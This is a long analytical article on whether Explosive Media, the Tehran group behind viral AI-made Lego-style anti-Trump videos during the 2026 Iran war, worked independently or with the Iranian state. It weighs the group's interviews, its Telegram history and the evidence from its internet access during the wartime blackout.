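# Were the pro-Iran AI meme groups of the 2026 war independent or linked to the Iranian state?

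## The videos, their makers and the kinds of state tie in dispute

Explosive Media is a small group in Tehran that uses generative AI to make short animated videos in the style of the Lego films. It also goes by Explosive News, or Akhbar Enfejari in Persian. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the group released a series of English-language videos mocking Donald Trump, most of them set to rap, which tens of millions of people watched. Other people in Iran and abroad made similar videos, but the group's are the best known, and most of the dispute over who is behind such videos concerns Explosive Media.

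Two news stories from the week of the April ceasefire present the two sides of the dispute. In the Associated Press story *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative*, McNeil (2026) reported that analysts believe the groups behind the memes are cooperating with the government in Tehran. A day later, Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026) called the same people "self-described young Iranian activists".

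The question remains unsettled after eight months. On 30 November 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN aired an interview in which one of the makers, speaking under a pseudonym, again said that the group is independent and that the government does not run it. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), a Persian-language report on the interview, reported this claim alongside a contrary finding in RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, which classes the videos as "state-linked". RRM Canada (Rapid Response Mechanism Canada) is the unit of Canada's foreign ministry that tracks foreign information operations.

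Young activists can cooperate with their government, so both descriptions may be true. Whether they conflict depends on what kind of cooperation the analysts mean and what the group means by calling itself independent.

### What the videos look like

The video from the night of the ceasefire is typical. Trump had warned Iran that "a whole civilisation will die tonight", then announced on the evening of Tuesday 7 April, Washington time, that he would hold off. Within minutes, according to Ars Technica, the group was finishing its reply. In the video, a toy Trump colludes with the leaders of Gulf states, Iranian officials press a big red button labelled "back to the stone age", and Trump throws a chair at his own generals. Clips that circulated after the truce had similarly mocking captions. Onmanorama's *From Christ to lego Trump* (2026) quotes one that begins "Trump Surrendered. IRAN WON."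 and later uses the taunt TACO, short for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

An angrier video, with the slogan "vengeance for all", came out in late March. In NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup*, the researcher Sima Aghazadeh describes a plastic Trump fidgeting in a war room as missiles fly towards their targets. The missiles bear dedications, including "For Hiroshima" and "For Flight 655". Flight 655 was an Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The music is an AI-generated diss track, a rap song written to insult a rival.

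The insults draw on American domestic politics, often in detail. In a clip that McNeil describes, an Iranian commander raps "You thought you ran the globe, sitting on your throne" while Trump falls into a bullseye made of the "Epstein files", the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Another clip has a rap that calls Trump a "loser". In 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* (2026), Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy, a Washington think tank, lists the recurring themes of Iran's wartime videos as missiles and revenge, a link between Epstein's victims and the children killed in a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and "a cartoonish antisemitism". Readers can easily miss the antisemitism in coverage that treats the clips as a joke at Trump's expense. To Vima's *How Iran is gaining ground in the information war* also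 calls the memes often antisemitic, and mentions videos that show the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as America's puppet master.

Making these videos doesn't take a large studio. Small Wars Journal puts the staff at fewer than ten and quotes a spokesperson who said that, working full time, they could make a two-minute video in about 24 hours. Aghazadeh thinks the wider set of Iranian memes, including these videos, was made with simple off-the-shelf AI models and consumer apps. 404 Media was more cautious, writing that outsiders didn't know exactly who the makers were or which tools they used. If Aghazadeh is right, the videos' polish is poor evidence of state funding, since a few friends with laptops could achieve it. It is harder to explain how the makers got the videos online while the state was cutting most Iranians off the internet, and the analysts' case for a state tie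 relies heavily on this point.

One Lego-style video from the same weeks clearly came from the state. Revayat-e Fath, a state-run institute, made the two-minute animation, which has no dialogue, and state television showed it, according to Naharnet's *Iran deploys Lego-style animation in propaganda war with US, Israel*. It shows toy versions of Trump and Netanyahu ordering the bombing of Iranian civilians and includes a dedication to the schoolgirls of Minab, according to Adnkronos' *Iran, Tehran’s ‘Lego’ propaganda, video shows Trump and Netanyahu with the devil* (2026).

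The two sets of videos are easy to confuse, and someone seems to have done so. RRM Canada reproduces a TikTok post by the British channel GB News and identifies the clip in it as Explosive Media's, but the text GB News put on the clip reads "Iran state TV releases Lego animated propaganda video". GB News may have credited the state with the group's work, or RRM Canada may have credited the group with the state's. State television may also have shown one of the group's clips. Anyone relying on a passing remark that "Iranian state TV" made the Lego videos should check which video the speaker had seen.

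RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users worldwide saw one of the group's videos in March 2026, and thinks the true figure was probably nearer 200 million because platforms kept taking the videos down. Elsewhere in the same report, however, 83 million is the number of views, and one person can account for many views. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the number of separate people is less certain.

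### Chronology

Explosive Media was active before the 2026 war that made it famous. RRM Canada dates the group's first presence on Telegram and Instagram, the two most popular platforms in Iran, to 25 June 2025. Its early videos were about that month's twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. They were a minute long and in Persian, with human hosts talking to the camera, and few people watched them.

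Early in 2026 protests spread across Iran, and the authorities responded with a crackdown that included severe internet restrictions, which were still in force when McNeil wrote in April. The war began on 28 February with joint US-Israeli strikes, which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 7 March, Explosive Media switched to English and to AI-made Lego-style figures, and its view counts jumped. The group then opened accounts on TikTok, Rumble, Threads, Bluesky, Spotify and other services. It kept posting Persian material for its original audience on Telegram, some of it still with human hosts.

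By the ceasefire of 7–8 April it had released more than a dozen videos, by Ars Technica's count. YouTube suspended its account that month, and Iran's foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of trying to "suppress the truth" about the war, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The group kept releasing videos after the heavy fighting ended. In July it released Lego-style videos threatening the American activist Laura Loomer and other pro-Israel figures, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer*.

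These dates are consistent with both sides' accounts, so the timing alone cannot show which is right. The group had been posting for eight months before the first strike, so it was plainly not created for this war. That supports the view that its members were activists already at work who eventually found a format that spread. But the group changed its language, style and target audience all at once, one week into the war, as it might also have done if someone had asked it to.

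### Five kinds of tie

Writers on the subject use "linked", "backed", "affiliated" and "cooperating" more or less interchangeably, but the words cover at least five different relationships between a state and a group that makes propaganda. To tell them apart, suppose a woman in Shiraz draws cartoons of American generals and posts them online.

Toleration means that the state lets a cartoonist work when it could stop her. For example, the police in her city might close other cartoonists' accounts but leave hers alone, though she may never have spoken to an official.

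Amplification means that state outlets or officials repost or praise a maker's work. For example, an Iranian ambassador in Africa might like one of her cartoons and share it with the embassy's followers, and she would find out afterwards from her phone notifications.

In a purchase, the state pays only for work that already exists. For example, a state television channel pays a cartoonist for the right to show a cartoon she drew last month for her own reasons.

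In a commission, the channel asks her for work she has not yet made, such as six cartoons to mark an anniversary, and pays her on delivery. The channel chooses the occasion and may choose the subject, but she decides what else to draw that year.

Direction means control over the output as a whole. For example, an official might tell an artist every Saturday what to draw that week and strike out captions he dislikes.

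Each of these ties needs its own evidence, because one can exist without another. The ambassador could just as well have shared a cartoon by a Brazilian, whose work Iran has no power to stop and so cannot be said to tolerate. EBU Spotlight's *'Slopaganda'* found that Iran's embassy accounts did something similar, sharing memes about Trump by third parties with no links to the government. Direction and payment can also occur separately. A volunteer in a politician's youth wing may take orders every day without being paid, while a studio that sells finished clips to a ministry may take no orders from anyone.

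Arguments about Explosive Media often shift from one kind of state tie to another within a sentence. RTÉ reasoned that the group "would have been shut down by now" if it lacked the government's support. The premise is reasonable given how Iran polices speech, but it shows only that the government tolerates the group, and "support" suggests a good deal more. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, was more careful. It noted that the makers had acknowledged the Iranian government as a customer, but said it remained unclear whether they took direct orders from Tehran. Even "customer" is ambiguous, since it could mean that the government bought finished work or that it ordered new work.

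Some of these ties are also easier for outsiders to see than others. Anyone can check whether an embassy reposted a clip, and a channel that survives for months in Tehran is more or less by definition tolerated. Evidence of payments and orders is in bank records and private messages, which investigators working from public posts normally can't read. So evidence accumulates for the weaker ties, reposts and toleration, and a large amount of it can be mistaken for proof of payments or orders.

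Sources also differ on which part of the state is involved. Aghazadeh points out that Iran has overlapping institutions and rival centres of power, so a tie to one is not automatically a tie to the others. The Jerusalem Post calls Explosive Media "IRGC-linked", after the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces with its own media outlets. RRM Canada judges that the group is likely linked to Saeed Jalili, a politician who represents the supreme leader on the Supreme National Security Council. Evidence of a link to Jalili would not show a link to the IRGC. RRM Canada's claim also rests on one man's association with Jalili, which may be a clue to one of the five ties but is not itself one of them.

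### What "independent" can mean

"Independent", the group's favourite word for itself, is no more exact. A maker of propaganda might call itself independent because nobody pays it, nobody tells it what to say, or merely because the state does not own it. An advertising agency with a ministry as a client is independent only in the last sense, at least while it works on the ministry's account. The youth-wing volunteer is independent in the first sense, being unpaid, but in no other way that matters.

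Explosive Media has claimed different kinds of independence at different times. In April, it mostly stressed financial independence, telling McNeil that it had no funding and was a group of friends working unpaid on their own computers. In a BBC interview that RTÉ summarised later that month, a spokesperson said that the group was editorially independent and that the Iranian government was a "customer". By November, the maker who spoke to CGTN was naming music sales and licensing as sources of income and saying instead that the government does not run the group.

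RFE/RL treats the "customer" remark as an admission after an earlier denial. The group had told McNeil that it had no connection to the government, and it is hard to dispute that selling work to a government is a connection, whichever sense of "independent" one uses. The remark does not refute the group's claim to editorial independence, because a group can have a state customer and still choose its own targets and write its own jokes. But it does give readers reason to want better evidence for that claim than the group's word.

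## The case for independence: what the makers say about themselves

The makers' account of themselves is plausible. In it, a few Iranians in their early twenties ran a Telegram channel for people much like them. They already knew how to use AI tools when the bombing of Tehran began, and soon afterwards they found a format that foreigners would watch. They revere the late supreme leader and want Iran to win, so their videos can suit the government without the government ordering them. Wars produce many such supporters, and not all of them work for the state.

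If this is right, the politics of the group's videos prove very little about its ties to the state. Both an IRGC employee and an admirer at home might make a clip praising the IRGC. Judging the group's account requires evidence beyond its own word.

### What the group has told interviewers

In early April a representative told The New Yorker that the channel was independent, calling it "a student-led media team with a background in social activism", according to NDTV's *As Iran's Lego-Style War Videos Go Viral, Meet The Team Behind Them*. The representative said the members stayed anonymous for safety, and joked that American strikes had hit some of their old universities. HonestReporting, an advocacy group that monitors coverage of Israel, quotes a stronger phrase from the same profile, "totally independent", and criticises the magazine for letting the group describe itself this way despite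 "credible concerns" about its links to the regime. The criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't help establish whether the group has such links.

Metodo Viral, a marketing site, recounts more of the exchange, but its account is second-hand and loose, so it should be read with some caution. In its version, the representative denies any tie to the government, the military or state television. When a fact-checker pressed him, he asked whether the fact-checker could prove having no connection to the actress Jennifer Lawrence. The site rightly calls this evasive, though he had a point, since nobody can produce a document showing that a relationship does not exist. The group could still have offered some evidence, for instance by having a lecturer who had taught its members speak to the magazine on the condition that no names be printed.

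bne IntelliNews' *Iran fights propaganda war with Lego Trump and AI rap* (2026), like Naharnet, credits a two-minute Lego-style animation from early in the war to a state-run institute called Revayat-e Fath. The representative said that the name was the Persian title of two of the group's own videos, *Victory Chronicles* 1 and 2. Metodo Viral's retelling is too vague to tell whether he meant the animation that state television showed. If he did, reporters mistook a title for a studio, and the group made the one Lego video that looked plainly official. If he meant two other videos, the group had given them the name of a state institute, which slightly weakens its claim to have no connection with the state.

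The group gave its fullest denial on 9 April, when it told McNeil that it had no connection to the government and that its members were friends working voluntarily, "paying for our own internet, using our own laptops and computers". It also told him that it made and uploaded the videos from inside Iran, a detail that the Fortune (2026) version of the story uses to introduce the group. The claim about location deserves more weight than the rest because it did not help the group's case. Most Iranians had no international internet access at the time, so admitting to posting from inside the country raised the question of who had allowed it. A front could have claimed to be a few students abroad. But the group had run a Persian channel from Iran for months, and it may have had little chance of hiding its location.

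The most specific description of the group comes from an interview with its founder in *Inside the Lego World of Explosive Media*, an undated data project on the group's Telegram posts up to 9 April. He said the team had fewer than ten people, all aged 25 or under, and mentioned growing up with *Captain Tsubasa*, a Japanese cartoon about football. Later in April, a spokesperson called the Iranian government a "customer" in an interview with the BBC.

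In late May, as the authorities began to restore internet access, the group publicly greeted Iranians who had been offline for months, according to The National's *Group behind AI Lego videos greets Iranians as internet blackout ends* (2026). A newspaper called Delo supposedly also reported on the group that month, but searches in English, Slovenian and Ukrainian did not find the report. More than one newspaper has that name, so it is unclear which one is meant or whether it did its own reporting.

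The tone had changed by July, partly because the group had a different interviewer. The Press Project's *Iran's Lego team* (2026) is an interview by Sissy Fragho, a Greek digital activist, with an introduction that says the videos "won all our hearts". Fragho asked why the videos had spread, and the group credited first God's grace and then "the power and legacy of our martyred leader", meaning Khamenei. When she asked what the group's members disliked about the Iranian government, they replied, "We don't discuss our country's internal criticisms with foreign audiences." She did not ask how many members the group had, who paid them or who decided what they made.

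The refusal to criticise the government is weak evidence of a link to the state. A state employee would refuse, but so would a patriot in wartime or a frightened student in a country that had put down nationwide protests a few months earlier. The wording does at least imply that there are criticisms to discuss.

CGTN's interviewee in November, who called himself "Mr Explosive", repeated the claim of independence, as Gooya News reports.

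These statements describe the team fairly consistently. The founder's figure of fewer than ten matches the one in Small Wars Journal, and his age limit of 25 fits a team that calls itself student-led. "Student-led" leaves room for members who aren't enrolled, and the joke about "old" universities suggests that some had already left university. The description McNeil got a week later, "a group of friends", is compatible with all of this. Neither the July interview nor Gooya News's summary of the November one adds anything on size, age or studies, so all of these details date from April.

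The group has always said that it runs itself, but it no longer denies all contact with the state. It may have dropped that denial because it was caught out. Or the government may have first bought something from the group after 9 April, in which case the denial to McNeil was true at the time. The date of the first sale would settle this.

### The Telegram channel before the war

The best support for the makers' account comes from what they posted before foreigners were paying attention, not from any interview. *Inside the Lego World of Explosive Media* is based on those posts. The project collected 2,840 messages from 31 December 2025 to 9 April 2026, except for two weeks in January when the collection broke down.

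Much of the channel's content had nothing to do with America. It posted a lot of news and geopolitics, but also jokes about the night before an exam, compilations of lines from Iranian films, and many posts about snow. On 1 January it posted instructions for making a Christmas portrait with Gemini, Google's AI model, including detailed prompt settings and a warning to first turn on a VPN, which can get around geographical blocks. Days later it posted a tutorial on spotting AI-generated images.

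The posts are unlikely to have been faked as a cover story, because they were in Persian and appeared before any foreign magazine had asked the group anything. They make it likely that the people running the channel were young, as they say, and were comfortable with AI tools two months before the war, which weakens the argument that someone must have given the group its skills in March. The posts don't show who funded the group, however, since a state body that wanted a youth channel would also hire people in their twenties and let them joke about exams.

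The project also makes a much bolder claim, that the channel went from "anti-regime to pro-regime in one night" when the first strikes hit, but the examples don't support it. If true, it would be the strongest argument for independence, because a state outlet would be unlikely to attack the state during mass protests. One example is a speaker who told people to protest "within a framework", which is roughly what a cautious official would tell them. Another is a commentator who warned viewers not to trust Axios, an American news site. The third is mockery of the appointment of an economic adviser, Mohammad Reza Farzin, which is real criticism, but only of one appointment. In the same weeks, the channel published an investigation arguing from the filming location that footage of the protests was fake, which the authorities can only have welcomed.

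So the channel looks broadly loyal in January, with some freedom to mock. It mocked the appointment in Persian, for Iranians, which fits what the group told Fragho in July about keeping criticism away from foreigners. The mockery would fit equally well if the channel were close to one of the rival centres of power in Tehran, whose supporters routinely mock each other's appointees.

Sources also disagree about when the Lego figures first appeared. NDTV dates the Lego-style videos to the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. If that is right, the group had its format nine months before it became famous, and the switch in March would need much less explanation. But RRM Canada and the Telegram project both date the first Lego videos to March 2026. NDTV was retelling another publication's interview and may have confused the channel's first videos with its first Lego ones.

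### Whether fewer than ten people could make the videos

Animation used to need a studio and weeks of skilled labour, so a finished film was some evidence of a budget. With AI tools, that inference mostly no longer holds. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University in South Carolina, told RTÉ that content like this "would have taken a minimum of weeks to produce" just a few years ago. 404 Media also identifies speed and scale as what is new, since AI tools let Iranian propagandists produce lavish cartoons in quantity.

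The group says a two-minute video takes about 24 hours to make. IranWire puts the group's output at two or more videos a week, and the count of more than a dozen between 7 March and the ceasefire implies roughly three. If the 24-hour figure is accurate, that leaves about half the week free, and the pace isn't especially demanding for eight or nine people.

The group also posted on Telegram. The Telegram project describes a steady 60 to 80 posts a day, but its own totals, 2,840 messages over 86 days, come to about 33 a day, or three or four per member. That is manageable, since many of the posts pass on other people's clips and news, but the workload begins to resemble a job. The 24-hour figure in Small Wars Journal also implies full-time work, which would be surprising for a circle of student volunteers. Still, plenty of 22-year-olds live with their parents and can work for nothing during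 a war, when classes may not be running. Unpaid work becomes less plausible as the months pass, and the group has since named sources of income.

The group's speed has also made people suspicious, but a tip-off from an official isn't needed to explain it. On the night of the ceasefire, the group was finishing its reply, a two-minute animation, within minutes of Trump's announcement. That is too little time to make one from scratch, but the announcement followed a public threat, and a team that had spent the day on a video about that threat would have needed only a new ending.

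The founder said that the group's AI tools were either "developed in-house" or reached through a VPN because of sanctions. By "developed in-house" he probably meant something modest, such as scripts that chain existing tools together, or a freely downloadable model adapted to produce toy figures. He refused to name any of the tools ("That's part of the magic"), so this is a guess. If he meant that the group had built a video-generating model from scratch, the remark would count against its independence, because someone else would have had to pay for computing power that a group of students could not afford.

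A Greek group that campaigns to close the American base at Souda Bay in Crete has also begun to produce similar videos, according to The Press Project. If it can take up the format, making such videos doesn't require the Iranian state, although copying a style is easier than inventing it and the Greek videos may be worse.

None of this means that the group did work alone. A ministry can hire eight people as easily as eighty.

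### The argument from cultural fluency

Mahsa Alimardani, a director at WITNESS, a human-rights group that works on AI and video evidence, argues instead that the videos show too much knowledge of America to be the work of amateurs. She told McNeil that the meme war is the work of institutions that know what Americans are familiar with and which pop-culture references will appeal to them. Other analysts in the same story trace the makers' grasp of American politics to a programme that the Iranian government has run for decades to spread narratives against the United States and Israel.

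The claim is plausible for the meme war as a whole, because much of it came from Iranian embassies, which are institutions. To Vima reports that the embassy in Thailand posted a joke about "covfefe", a garbled word from a tweet in Trump's first term. The writer or a colleague had been following American politics for a long time. But Alimardani was speaking of the whole campaign, and what is true of the embassies may not be true of one group in Tehran.

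The pro-Iran memes refer to subjects that were already all over English-language social media, often as jokes Americans had made. McNeil lists references to the bruising on Trump's right hand, the quarrels within the MAGA movement and Pete Hegseth's confirmation hearing as defence secretary. The group's own videos add the Epstein files, and one ends with Trump planting an Israeli flag on the dome of the Capitol. IranWire cites English-language reports that the videos don't really create new narratives and mostly recirculate existing divisions in the society they target. A decades-old state programme could do that, but so could someone who spends three hours a day on X.

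The lyrics would once have been harder to write, because rhyming insults in idiomatic English are difficult for someone who learned the language at school, and small mistakes can ruin a rap. Language models now write such verses on request, explain why an American would find a line funny, and offer alternatives. The NUS Middle East Institute describes the rap in the clips as AI-generated. It is unclear how much of the wording came from a model rather than the team, but fluent English is now weak evidence of where the writers studied or who trained them.

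The institutional explanation also doesn't easily account for the timing. RTÉ notes that the videos surprised observers who were used to "death to America" and other tired slogans from Iran's ageing rulers. If the government had been cultivating this fluency for decades, it is odd that so little of it showed before 2026. Two obvious candidates for what changed are the tools and the age of the people using them. Either could also explain the embassies' sudden wit, since embassies can use AI and hire young staff too.

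IranWire points out that the videos also mock Trump in phrases common in Iranian state rhetoric, and at times compare him to Pharaoh. These phrases might come from an official script, but Iranians under 25 have heard that rhetoric all their lives, and a believer would use it without prompting.

Fluency is therefore weak evidence of a state link, because by 2026 it didn't distinguish state institutions from students. Alimardani's second argument, about internet access, is much harder for the group to answer.

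### Six interviews and one source

By the end of November the group had given its account to at least six interviewers. Telling it so often, to such different people, has added very little support for it.

The group's interviews don't corroborate one another, even when they appear in different outlets. Corroboration has to come from someone who is in a position to know and who might have contradicted the story. Different members may have spoken (a "representative", the "founder", "Mr Explosive"), but they share an interest and could have agreed on what to say.

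To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an independent group would call itself independent 99 times in 100, and a state front 95 times in 100. Hearing the claim then multiplies the odds that the group is independent by 99/95, or about 1.04, which raises an even chance to about 51 per cent. A second interview adds less evidence than the first, because either kind of group would repeat what it had already said in public. The "customer" remark matters more than all the denials together, because a front would want to avoid saying it, and so would a group that had just told the Associated Press it had no connection to the government.

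The members' anonymity makes all this worse, though it isn't suspicious in itself. They told The New Yorker that they feared for their safety, and according to Metodo Viral they feared that fame would make them targets in the military campaign. American and Israeli aircraft were bombing their city at the time, and they had just made tens of millions of people laugh at the American president. Anyone in that position would have reason to stay anonymous, regardless of who, if anyone, was paying them.

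The human hosts of the group's Persian videos show their faces, so the group's anonymity can't be hiding all of its members from the Iranian authorities, who would have little trouble identifying someone from a video posted in Tehran. The hosts may not be the people who make the Lego videos, or they may have accepted a risk their colleagues did not. Either way, the anonymity mainly keeps foreigners from checking who the members are.

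A foreigner who knew the members' names could check some things. University records would show whether they were students. Former classmates could say what they did before 2025 and whether any of them had worked for a state outlet. The platforms also hold relevant data, such as log-in records. Small Wars Journal reports that YouTube blocked the channel on 12 April under its policies on "spam, deceptive practices and scams", a category broad enough to cover a government operation or a few students running too many accounts.

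## The case for cooperation: internet access during the blackout

The argument that has most damaged Explosive Media's claim of independence is that the group had internet access during the blackout. The Iranian state cut nearly everyone in the country off from the international internet during the war, yet Explosive Media, by its own account, kept uploading videos from inside Iran. Newspapers usually credit this argument to "analysts", but in the story that most of them ran, it comes from one analyst, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS.

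### One story under many headlines

People who cite the Los Angeles Times for the claim that the meme-makers are secretly cooperating with Tehran are most likely citing McNeil's Associated Press story of 9 April. Other outlets often republish Associated Press stories under new headlines, and this one appeared widely. The San Mateo Daily Journal, a Californian newspaper, ran it as *Pro-Iran groups have used AI to troll Trump*, and Euronews reworked it as *Pro-Iran groups using AI to troll Trump* (Blackburn, 2026). All of these versions rest on the same reporting and should count as one source.

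McNeil wrote that unnamed analysts trace the memes to groups with apparent links to the Iranian government. According to a subheading further down, analysts believe that the groups are "cooperating with the government". The word "secretly" does not appear in his text. He then quoted three people by name. Neil Lavie-Driver, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, said that Iran was fighting a propaganda war and wanted to sow enough discontent to make the West give in. Nancy Snow, a scholar of propaganda, said that the makers were turning popular culture against the country that leads the world in it. Neither remark is evidence about who made the videos, since Lavie-Driver was describing Iran's aims and Snow's comment would be equally true of makers with no link to the state.

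Alimardani told McNeil that anyone with the bandwidth to generate and upload such content is "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". "Unofficially" could cover many things besides a secret arrangement.

Different versions of the story also made the case look stronger or weaker. Fortune's version that morning, *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, does not include the group's denial of government ties and funding, which appears in the version PBS published in the afternoon. Euronews also left out the denial, but it softened the AP's wording. McNeil had written that the videos' sophistication and internet access "indicate" ties to government offices, and Euronews changed this to "suggest".

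### Alimardani's argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The state had cut nearly all Iranians off from the international internet.
2. Explosive Media makes its videos in Iran and uploads them from there.
3. Doing so takes a good and fairly steady connection.
4. In Iran at that time, only people with some kind of official permission had one.

If all four are true, someone in authority let the group online, and Alimardani counts that as cooperation.

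In *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment dated 18 March, Alimardani (2026) bases her reading of permission on a statement made by the government's spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, on 10 March: "For those who can carry our voice further, opportunities will be provided." Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad, translates the phrase as "those who can better deliver the message", while heise online's *White SIM cards* quotes a stricter version, in which the equipment is available only to those who can carry "our voice to others". In every version, access depends on whether a person can spread the government's message. On 15 March, an interviewer on CBS News asked the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, why he had internet access when his compatriots did not, and he replied "because I'm the voice of Iranians".

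Alimardani calls this a transaction, in which the state provides internet access in exchange for amplification. Her essay does not mention Explosive Media, but the group seems to fit Mohajerani's description as well as any. It had switched to English three days before she spoke and already had a foreign audience.

Alimardani has studied Iran's internet controls for more than a decade. She also campaigns on the subject and helped start a coalition that wants satellite internet placed under international governance, but other monitors confirm most of her facts about the blackout.

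### The blackout and its exemptions

Iran cut off access to the international internet twice in early 2026. McNeil's story conflates the two shutdowns by describing the restrictions as part of the crackdown on protests. *Iran's Two-Wave Internet Blackout*, from the National Iranian American Council, a Washington advocacy group, distinguishes them. The first shutdown began on 8 January and lasted about 20 days, after which the authorities allowed partial, heavily filtered service. The second began on 28 February, when the first American and Israeli strikes hit. If the group's first Lego video dates from 7 March, the second shutdown is the relevant one for judging its internet access.

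The blackout cut internet access in Iran to roughly 1 per cent of pre-war levels shortly after the first strikes, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, cited by SBS News (2026). By 17 April access had risen only to 2 per cent, an increase that experts attributed to the sale of a new class of permit, according to IranWire's *After 49 Days Offline, Iran Officials Oppose Internet Return* (2026). The first signs of recovery came on 26 May, 88 days after the cut, according to *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) by Filterwatch, a project that monitors internet controls in Iran.

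The state imposed the blackout in a way that allowed exemptions. *From War to Sovereignty*, by the Georgia Tech outage monitor IODA, compares the February cut with an earlier wartime shutdown in which Iran's networks kept announcing their routes to the rest of the world as usual, but almost nothing behind those routes responded to outside probes. Because the authorities applied the block behind the routes, they could let chosen users through, which they could not have done by severing a cable. In that earlier shutdown, they began to do so within 24 hours.

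The best-known exemption is the "white SIM", an unfiltered mobile line whose holder can open X, Telegram or Instagram directly. Some version of it has existed since at least 2013, by Alimardani's account, and the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which sets internet policy, formalized it in July 2025. Larger institutions instead get access at specific premises, according to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026). *The price of access* describes a similar arrangement for some businesses, often through a chamber of commerce, with access that worked only at a given location and for a limited time.

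"Internet Pro", a paid service for approved professionals and businesses, officially launched on 14 April, a week after the ceasefire, according to IODA. In Gulf News' *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*, a customer describes paying about $11 for a first 50 gigabytes. Unless the service was quietly on sale earlier, the group could not have used it for the more than a dozen videos it posted before the ceasefire.

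Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people had exemptions. Modern Ghana's *Inside Iran’s new two-tier internet access, as blackout drags on* gives no number, but reports that in mid-April NetBlocks saw regime figures and "approved influencers" still posting freely. Research by the fact-checkers at Factnameh, cited by Filterwatch, also found that in both blackouts independent and reformist news outlets stopped publishing while a select group of state-linked and IRGC-affiliated channels continued.

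On this measure, Explosive Media looks more like the second set of channels than the first. Its Telegram channel stayed busy through the first six weeks of the war. It would help to know whether it also kept posting through the January blackout, when it had no foreign audience and therefore much less to offer in return for internet access, but the Telegram project's collection has a gap that month.

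### Testing the premises

The first premise is solid. But even at 1 per cent of normal access, a great many people in a country of 90 million could still have been online, and not all of them had permission.

The second rests mainly on the group's own statements. RRM Canada also calls the group Tehran-based, but its members could be in Tehran while someone uploads its work from elsewhere. A relative in Istanbul, for example, could generate and post everything from a script sent as a short message, and the group would then have a good reason to lie about it. This is the simplest objection to Alimardani's argument, because sending a script takes almost no bandwidth. But the relative would have had to be available at all hours, given how fast the group responded to the ceasefire, and the group would have had to tell the Associated Press something false that made it look worse.

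Bandwidth, the subject of the third premise, is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A two-minute high-definition video is roughly 100 megabytes. If the group used a commercial AI model, the company's servers did the heavy computing, and the group only had to send instructions and download short clips. Even if it threw away ten clips for each one it kept, a finished video would use only about a gigabyte, and the $11 package in the Gulf News story would cover nearly 50 videos. If the group ran models on its own computers, as the founder's "developed in-house" might imply, it needed even less data.

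The group did need a connection that stayed up. It followed American news closely enough to respond the same night, posted to Telegram dozens of times a day, and released about three videos a week. The temporary connections that some Iranians bought during the war often failed after a short time. The speed and frequency of the group's posts are therefore better evidence of privileged access than the size of its files.

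Most of the doubt concerns the fourth premise, because some people got online without the state's permission. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, reported that only "selected, pro-government individuals and companies" had been allowed internet access since the start of the war. This may well be right about whom the state allowed online.

One way to get online was satellite internet through Starlink, whose terminals connect straight to a satellite and bypass Iran's networks. Alimardani's essay lists the drawbacks: the dishes have to be smuggled in, the company can switch the service off, and anyone whose device the police later search is in serious danger. Iran also jams the signal, raids homes for dishes and threatens owners with long prison sentences. A group that revered the supreme leader might have hesitated to break his successors' law, though not everyone on the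 government's side did. In January, reports described Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, routing its attacks through Starlink. Using Starlink would therefore not prove that the group had no ties to the government.

Circumvention software was more common. *The price of access* cites a figure from the Tehran Chamber of Commerce's e-commerce association that about 82 per cent of Iranian users rely on a VPN. A VPN is normally enough to reach a blocked site, but during the blackout there was usually no international connection for it to run over. Even so, The National (2026) reports that some people got through with "elaborate and expensive VPN configurations". It doesn't give a wartime price, but once service returned in May, a resident of a southern city paid the equivalent of $1.70 for a month of unlimited use. Eight or nine friends could have shared a much larger bill, and they would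 describe that as "paying for our own internet". Someone with a white SIM could truthfully say the same, since a white SIM presumably comes with a phone bill. Mesh apps, whose downloads also rose according to The National, can be ruled out because they pass messages between nearby phones and can't be used to post to TikTok.

A more ordinary possibility is that the group used internet access granted to someone else. If one member's father ran an import business with access through the chamber of commerce, for example, the group could have uploaded its videos from his office. No official would have approved the videos or known about them. Alimardani's "unofficially" might be broad enough to include this, but "cooperating" would then mean much less than it usually does.

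The group could have used any of these routes to upload one video, or a week's worth. It is less likely to have relied on them for nearly three months without a visible interruption, so official permission remains the most likely explanation. But all the evidence for this concerns Iranians in general. Neither McNeil's story nor Alimardani's essay shows how this group connected.

Alimardani recounts that in November 2025, an X feature that shows where an account is based exposed pro-government figures who were posting from Iran without a VPN, which meant that they had white SIMs. Some had long been seen as opposition voices and had publicly claimed to be persecuted, so a person's own claim to be independent should not be taken on trust. The same feature could have been used to check Explosive Media's X account while the blackout lasted, but McNeil's story does not mention such a check.

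### The argument that needs no bandwidth

RTÉ called the makers' links to the regime "unclear" but reached a similar conclusion, saying that the group would otherwise have been shut down. That argument does not depend on how the group got online, so the possibility that it used smuggled satellite dishes or relatives in Istanbul does not rebut it.

It also addresses the weak point in Alimardani's argument. Even if the group started out on an illegal connection in early March, by the end of the month it was famous, state media had reposted its work, and the human hosts of its Persian videos had shown their faces. The security services could see that these people were online when almost nobody else was, and could have asked how. If the group had no permit, the authorities let it break a law that they were enforcing against others. In early April, for example, the police arrested a man they accused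 of selling VPN access.

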